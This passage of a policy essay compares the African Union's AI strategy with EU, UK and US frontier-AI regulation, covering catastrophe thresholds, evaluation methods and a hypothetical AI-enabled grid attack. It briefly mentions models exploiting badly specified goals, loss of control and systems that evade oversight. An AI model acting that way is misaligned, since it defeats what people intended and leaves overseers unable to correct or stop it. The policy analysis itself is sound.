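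A second paper shares several authors with the first and deals with catastrophe more directly. In *Assessing the Case for Africa-Centric AI Safety Evaluations*, Ireri, Abungu and colleagues (2026) argue that companies test their models for conditions in rich countries and so may miss ways those models could cause disaster in Africa. They begin with the definition of disaster, which Anthropic and OpenAI set at thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A loss of $200 billion is about 6 per cent of the UK's annual GDP but more than 150 per cent of Kenya's, which is about $130 billion.

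Ireri and colleagues set the economic threshold for a catastrophe at 5 per cent of a country's GDP. For Kenya that is $6.5 billion, or about 18 days of national output. A payment system failure that cut output by a fifth would have to last three months to reach it. The $484 million in cybercrime losses that INTERPOL recorded across Africa is about 7 per cent of Kenya's threshold. In São Tomé and Príncipe, where GDP is about $822 million, the threshold is $41 million, which one large fraud could exceed. Tying the threshold to GDP captures disasters in small economies, but it also includes some events that few people would call catastrophes.

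The other threshold is death or grave injury for thousands of people over some months, or for hundreds within weeks. The harm must also be sudden, and it must be harm that would not have reached the threshold without frontier AI. Gradual job losses do not qualify, however large, so this framework could supplement the Strategy's list of risks but not replace it.

Ireri and colleagues explain how such harm could come about by separating the hazard (the source of danger) from vulnerability (the weakness that lets it do damage) and exposure (the people and systems it can reach). Their example is the World Health Organization's malaria eradication campaign of the 1950s and 1960s, which used much the same methods everywhere. It succeeded in many regions but failed in Africa, where the hazard was the same but health systems were weaker (vulnerability) and more people were at risk (exposure).

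The paper then adapts four methods for working out what could go wrong:

- **Reference class forecasting** starts from similar past disasters and adjusts for what AI adds. It is cheap, because it needs little more than desk research.
- **Structured expert elicitation** collects probabilities from experts and gives more weight to those who did well on questions with known answers. AI specialists would estimate what a model can do, and African health or conflict experts would estimate the local consequences.
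- **Scenario planning** tests a policy against several plausible futures. It can include people who are offline, for instance when AI-written incitement reaches them by radio.
- **System-theoretic process analysis** treats an accident as a failure of control and looks for the point at which control could break down.

The last of these is the least familiar. In a clinic, a nurse might check an AI system's treatment advice against the patient's record. If a power cut takes the records offline while the advice still arrives by phone, the nurse can no longer check it, even though neither the nurse nor the AI system has made a mistake. Testing the model alone would not reveal this problem.

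Ireri and colleagues offer a framework and report no evaluations of their own, so they show how AI could cause severe harm but not how likely it is. They concede that by focusing on existing dangers that AI makes worse, they leave out entirely new ones. They find no distinctly African mechanism for misalignment, where an AI system pursues something other than what people intended. A model that exploits a badly specified goal will do so in Africa as it would elsewhere, though languages and conditions unfamiliar to the model may expose the fault sooner.

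### Exposure, leverage and shared institutions

The Strategy's silence matters more if weak infrastructure leaves Africa more exposed to the misuse of frontier AI. Health systems in sub-Saharan Africa have little spare capacity for an emergency. Ireri and colleagues point out that only 40 per cent of the region's health facilities have reliable electricity. The region has 1.55 doctors, nurses and midwives per 1,000 people, against the 4.45 that the World Health Organization considers necessary for universal coverage.

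This argument is more limited for cyberattacks, because a clinic with paper records, though vulnerable in other ways, has no computer system to attack. Low connectivity therefore gives some protection, which will shrink as governments follow the Strategy's advice and adopt AI more widely. This change has already begun. In January 2026, the Gates Foundation and OpenAI announced a $50 million programme to bring AI tools to 1,000 clinics in Rwanda and other African countries.

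Biological misuse is different, because a pathogen can infect people who have never been online. Weak health systems increase the danger wherever the attack begins. The developer doesn't have to be a frontier company either. At the Global Center's webinar, speakers discussed work by Mino Health AI Labs, a health AI company, which indicated that a system trained on biological data could help design highly toxic agents. Even a government that cares only about risks to its own population would therefore find it hard to defend leaving weapons off the Commission's list.

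The argument from leverage is stronger, but it applies mainly to training. As with the AI Ethics Board, governments can still set conditions for what ministries buy and what companies sell in their markets. A company loses little by refusing a small country's conditions, so they work better if many countries set the same ones.

African states also make up 54 of the UN's 193 members, which helps them in diplomacy. In July 2026 the UN convened a two-day Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva to discuss, among other things, how to avoid "catastrophic harm", according to allAfrica (2026). Such a dialogue cannot bind companies, but a common African position could shape later rules. The Commission plans workshops to agree on common positions before major events, but it would first have to decide what African states want done about severe risks.

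Institutions built to deal with present harms would also provide some of the protection needed against catastrophic risk. For example, a team that tests whether the Hausa chatbot from the earlier sections answers questions about grants correctly could also test whether it refuses dangerous requests in Hausa, since safeguards that work in English may fail in other languages. The team could use the same Hausa speakers and much of the same software for both tests. Teams that respond to cyberattacks and laboratories that track disease outbreaks would be useful whether or not AI had caused the emergency.

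Other skills do not carry over. A data protection officer cannot judge whether a model gives real help to someone making a pathogen. Testing for this requires biologists, secure facilities and the developer's cooperation. The AI Ethics Board could ask for such tests but would need someone else to run them. Neither the Board nor the centre of excellence is known to exist yet.

A modest African team could afford simpler tests. Ireri and colleagues give a minimum price of $10 per million output tokens, the small pieces of text that a model produces, so 50 million tokens would cost at least $500. They estimate that such a project would cost up to $6,000 a month. That would take far heavier use, but it is still much less than the $40,000 to $300,000 they quote for the hardware to run the largest open models. The team could therefore start by testing safeguards in local languages through the companies'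 own services, and leave the biological work to a partnership with a foreign institute. Kenya could propose such a partnership through the international network of AI safety institutes, to which it already belongs.

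## How its view of risk compares with those of the EU, the UK and the US

The African Union's Continental AI Strategy points African governments to "emerging best practices" abroad for writing AI law. It gives three examples, none of them from the US: the EU AI Act, the "Canadian AI and Data Act" and "UK Artificial Intelligence Regulation".

Only the EU's example became law. The Canadian bill lapsed in January 2025, when the suspension of Parliament ended all unfinished government bills. The British example is probably either a 2023 government white paper, which had no legal force, or a private member's bill that lapsed before the 2024 election.

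### The European Union

The EU published the AI Act on 12 July 2024, six days before the AU Executive Council met to adopt the Strategy. The Act treats risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity, and sorts uses of AI into four tiers:

- **Banned uses**, such as social scoring.
- **High-risk uses**, such as analysing CVs, evaluating exams or assessing loan applications, to take the examples in Euronews (2025). Developers must manage the risks, use suitable data and make human oversight possible.
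- **Uses that people must disclose**, such as chatbots and deepfakes.
- **Everything else**, which carries almost no new duties.

The EU requires high-risk AI systems to be trained on data that suits the place where people will use them, which addresses a problem that also worries the AU Commission. A system that decides who receives a social grant counts as high-risk, so a developer could not train it for one population and sell it for another without checking that the data suits the second. But the rule protects only people in the EU.

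Tiers based on use do not suit a general-purpose model, which may have thousands of uses. The Act therefore places separate duties on providers of models with "systemic risk", meaning large-scale risk to health, safety, security, rights or society that comes from the most capable models and can spread through products built on them. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic calculations).

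A common way to estimate the computation needed to train a model is to multiply its number of parameters (its adjustable numbers) by the number of tokens in its training data, and then by six. A model with 100 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens would need about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, just over the EU's threshold. Its developer would have to test it, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. Computation is only a rough guide to danger, so the European Commission can also apply these duties to a smaller model.

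A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 shows developers how to comply with their mandatory duties. Signatories must assess four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also decide who inside the company oversees risk, owns it, monitors it and provides independent assurance, as the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains.

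Since then the EU has begun to enforce one part of the Act and postponed another. An amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. According to SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI*, most high-risk rules will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026, and those for AI built into products such as lifts or toys will apply from 2 August 2028. The amendment also bans systems that generate child sexual abuse material or explicit images of people without their consent.

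The EU's rules for general-purpose models became enforceable on 2 August 2026. The European Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The evaluation unit had only 36 staff at the time, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

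The AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, still started quickly, sending its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by November the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic about recent safety incidents. It also describes an open letter whose signatories complain that the most demanding duties still depend on what developers declare about themselves.

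### The United Kingdom

The British view in mid-2024 came largely from the AI Safety Summit, which the UK hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023, a few days after it published Annex B. There, the EU and 28 countries, including Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda, signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The UK also set up an AI Safety Institute to test frontier models with their developers' consent. On 17 July 2024, the day before the AU Executive Council met, the new Labour government said it would seek legislation on the most powerful models.

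The UK has not passed a general AI law. In February 2025 the government renamed its AI Safety Institute, which tests AI models, the AI Security Institute. It said the institute would focus on serious risks such as weapons and cyberattacks, and not on bias. This moved the UK further from the AU Commission, which treats bias as a central concern.

In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee confirmed in November that the UK has no legislative framework for frontier AI and that the institute is not a regulator. It counted ten gaps, including that nobody has a statutory right to examine a model before release, developers do not have to report incidents, and the government has no power to halt a model.

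Ministers now speak more urgently. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) describes loss of control as a danger to hospitals and utilities, and says the government will explore changes to a cybersecurity bill. The AI minister promised to legislate "wherever necessary". But Breese's *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (2026) reports that ministers were struggling to agree how far the rules should go and which risks they should address.

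### The United States

American federal policy has changed the most. In mid-2024 it was based on an executive order that President Biden had signed in October 2023. The order covered discrimination, privacy and workers as well as national security, so it overlapped with much of the Strategy's risk list. It also required developers to report safety tests of any model that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, ten times the EU's threshold.

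President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office, in January 2025. His AI Action Plan, published that July, presents AI mainly as a race that the US must win. It directs officials to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the government's voluntary guide to AI risk. The AU Commission treats all three as part of responsible AI policy. The US plan does address some severe risks. Under it, the federal testing centre, which the administration had renamed from the AI Safety Institute to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is to examine frontier models for dangers to national security.

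A second change came in June 2026 with a new executive order on frontier models. Models such as Claude Mythos had proved able to find and exploit serious software flaws on their own, which Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity* describes as the catalyst for the order. The National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, now decides which models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered". Developers are to give the government access to covered models for up to 30 days before "trusted partners" get it.

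Participation is voluntary, and the US executive order rules out compulsory licensing, according to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models*. The tests are classified. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and judges who meets it, so no outsider can catch its mistakes. The administration finished the detailed framework in August but had not published it by September, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported.

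In the US, binding rules on frontier AI come from the states. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. A similar New York law takes effect in January 2027.

Congress has produced drafts but no comparable law. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reports that Senate negotiators want to impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a House draft would suspend state laws for three years. The Senate text would also override state laws, so either bill could remove existing rules as well as add new ones.

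### Where the four part

| Question | AU Strategy | EU | UK | US federal government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is the central danger? | Exclusion, and dependence on ill-fitting imported AI | Harm to health, safety and rights; systemic risk | Misuse of frontier AI; loss of control | AI-enabled hacking; losing the lead to China |
| Is exclusion from AI a risk? | Yes, for people and economies | Mostly a matter for economic policy | Mostly a matter for economic policy | Treated as losing a race |
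| Do culture and language need protection? | Yes | Partly, through rules on data | Not a priority | Only as "American values" |
| Do frontier models get special rules? | No | Yes | No, only voluntary tests | Voluntary tests; rules in some states |
| Do the rules bind? | No | Yes | No frontier law | No, but some state laws do |

The AU, the EU, the UK and the US all fear being left behind. The British committee cites estimates that AI could add up to £38 billion a year to the economy, and argues that people will not adopt AI they don't trust. The AU Commission uses its estimate of what Africa could gain for much the same purpose. The Strategy differs from the others in its concern for people left out within a country, such as women and those who are offline.

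American and African aims conflict on culture. The Action Plan calls for other countries to adopt American chips, models and standards, and for models to reflect American values. The AU Commission lists outside influence through imported AI as a danger to sovereignty. An African government that accepted a subsidised American package might narrow the AI divide but also become more dependent on American technology.

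The four differ less clearly on loss of control than the table suggests. The African Union's strategy cites, in its background chapter, a 2021 resolution by the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, which asked states to keep AI under human control and to make this a human rights principle. The resolution is about people's right to have humans in charge, while British ministers worry about systems that evade oversight. A rule that let operators shut a system down would serve both aims. The resolution gave the AU Commission an African basis for such a rule, but the Commission did not build on it.

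### One hacking model in four places

Suppose a company in California releases a general-purpose model that is very good at finding flaws in software, and anyone with a bank card can use it. The model is available in an African country where one ageing control centre runs the whole electricity grid. A criminal abroad uses it to break into the control centre and cut the power. The table shows how each system would apply to this case.

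| Place | Who must assess the model? | Who may stop it? | Who answers for harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | The developer; the AI Office can also test it | The European Commission, but only in the EU | The developer, through fines and possibly lawsuits; the criminal |
| UK | Nobody; the institute tests if the developer agrees | Nobody has a specific power | The criminal; the developer's liability is weak |
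| US | Nobody under federal law; the developer under California's | No federal agency has a general licensing power | The criminal; perhaps the developer in civil court |
| African country | Nobody, unless national law says so | The government can refuse to buy it or try to block it | The criminal, if caught; suing the developer abroad is hard |

African users might still gain from the EU's powers. If European officials made a developer add a safeguard, the developer would probably add it everywhere, because running two versions costs money. But the developer could also leave the European market and keep selling in Africa.

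American prosecutors might also help. *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (Rubin, Gass and colleagues, 2026) notes that the June order tells the Attorney General to prioritise cases against people who use AI to break into computers. Punishing the attacker would not pay for the damage to the grid, however.

The "trusted partners" matter more to the grid operator because they can include companies that run critical infrastructure. Suppose an American utility gets the model 30 days before the public and needs 20 days to fix the flaws it finds, so it is ready by release day. An African utility with the same software but fewer engineers starts on release day and needs 60 days, which leaves it exposed for two months (all these figures are invented). The gap would shrink if the software's maker quickly sent every customer a fix. The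 Federation of American Scientists notes that the order has no public criteria for choosing trusted partners, so the African utility cannot tell whether it would qualify. The AU Commission could ask Washington for early access on behalf of African grid operators, which would require neither a new African law nor a testing laboratory.

A fixed financial threshold can also exclude severe damage to a small economy. California's definition of catastrophic risk requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from one incident. An attack in São Tomé and Príncipe could destroy property worth a year of national output and still fall below the $1 billion threshold. Ireri and colleagues found the same problem with company thresholds.

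If the model came from China with open weights, anyone could download and run it, and none of the powers to stop it would help much. The British committee warns that open-weight models are difficult to control once released. The African government would have to rely on protecting the grid with software updates, backups and staff who can operate it manually.

### Comparing a strategy with laws

The main objection to this comparison is that it sets a continental strategy beside statutes and agencies. The AU cannot legislate for its members as the EU can. It can draft treaties, but states choose whether to join, and Akana and King’ori say that a lack of ratifications has limited the Malabo Convention's influence. It would be unfair to criticise the Strategy for having no fines, or to judge a July 2024 text by what governments learned from the incidents of 2026.

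The objection weakens the contrast in the last row of the comparison table. The UK example weakens it further, because the UK is a rich state with a full parliament and has no binding law on frontier AI either. But the governments still differ in what they chose to discuss. The Bletchley declaration was not binding and came eight months before the Strategy, yet it mentioned catastrophic harm, and three AU members signed it. The AU Commission could also have defined which "advanced and complex" systems it meant without having any power to regulate them.

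Some differences favour the Strategy. It addresses exclusion, African languages and indigenous knowledge in a way that the frontier policies of the EU, the UK and the US do not closely match, and raising these subjects required no legal power.

### Whether to copy the EU

Legal scholars call the spread of European rules beyond Europe the "Brussels effect". It happens when companies follow those rules worldwide or when other governments copy them.

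The clearest evidence that African countries have copied EU rules comes from data protection. The limits on automated decisions that Akana and King'ori found in some African laws closely follow the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, including the phrase "legal effects". The evidence is weaker for AI. The Strategy calls for "risk-based" regulation, as the AI Act does, but the idea is older than the Act and many governments use it. Akana and King'ori report that Rwanda's policy seeks to adopt global best practices, while Benin mostly plans to update its existing rules and institutions. Neither approach amounts to copying the Act, and no African statute modelled on it is known to be in force.

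One argument for copying the Act is that some African companies must follow it anyway. Gao (2026) explains in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that it covers foreign providers if they sell AI systems in the EU or if organisations there use the output. If Kenya copied the Act, a Nairobi firm that sells a diagnostic tool to a German hospital would face one set of rules at home and abroad. Copying also saves drafting time and could reduce the fragmentation between neighbours that worries Akana and King'ori.

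The first argument against copying the EU's AI Act is that African governments may lack the capacity to enforce it. Gao reports that by March 2026 only eight EU countries had told the European Commission about their single contact point for market surveillance, which was due in August 2025. If richer states with established regulators were this late, a small African ministry would probably struggle more. The EU has also changed its own law within two years, so a government that copied the 2024 text would already have an outdated version. The Act contains nothing on the AI divide or on communities' ownership of their knowledge. Its strongest sanction, exclusion from the market, works because developers want European customers, and most African countries could not make the same threat alone.

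Copying the EU's rules in full therefore looks unwise for most African states, but copying a few duties could take little work. A law could require any developer that reports a serious incident to the EU's AI Office to send the same report to the national cybersecurity team if the model is on sale in the country. The developer would already have written the report, and the team would not need to test the model. Some companies might still refuse, citing confidentiality.
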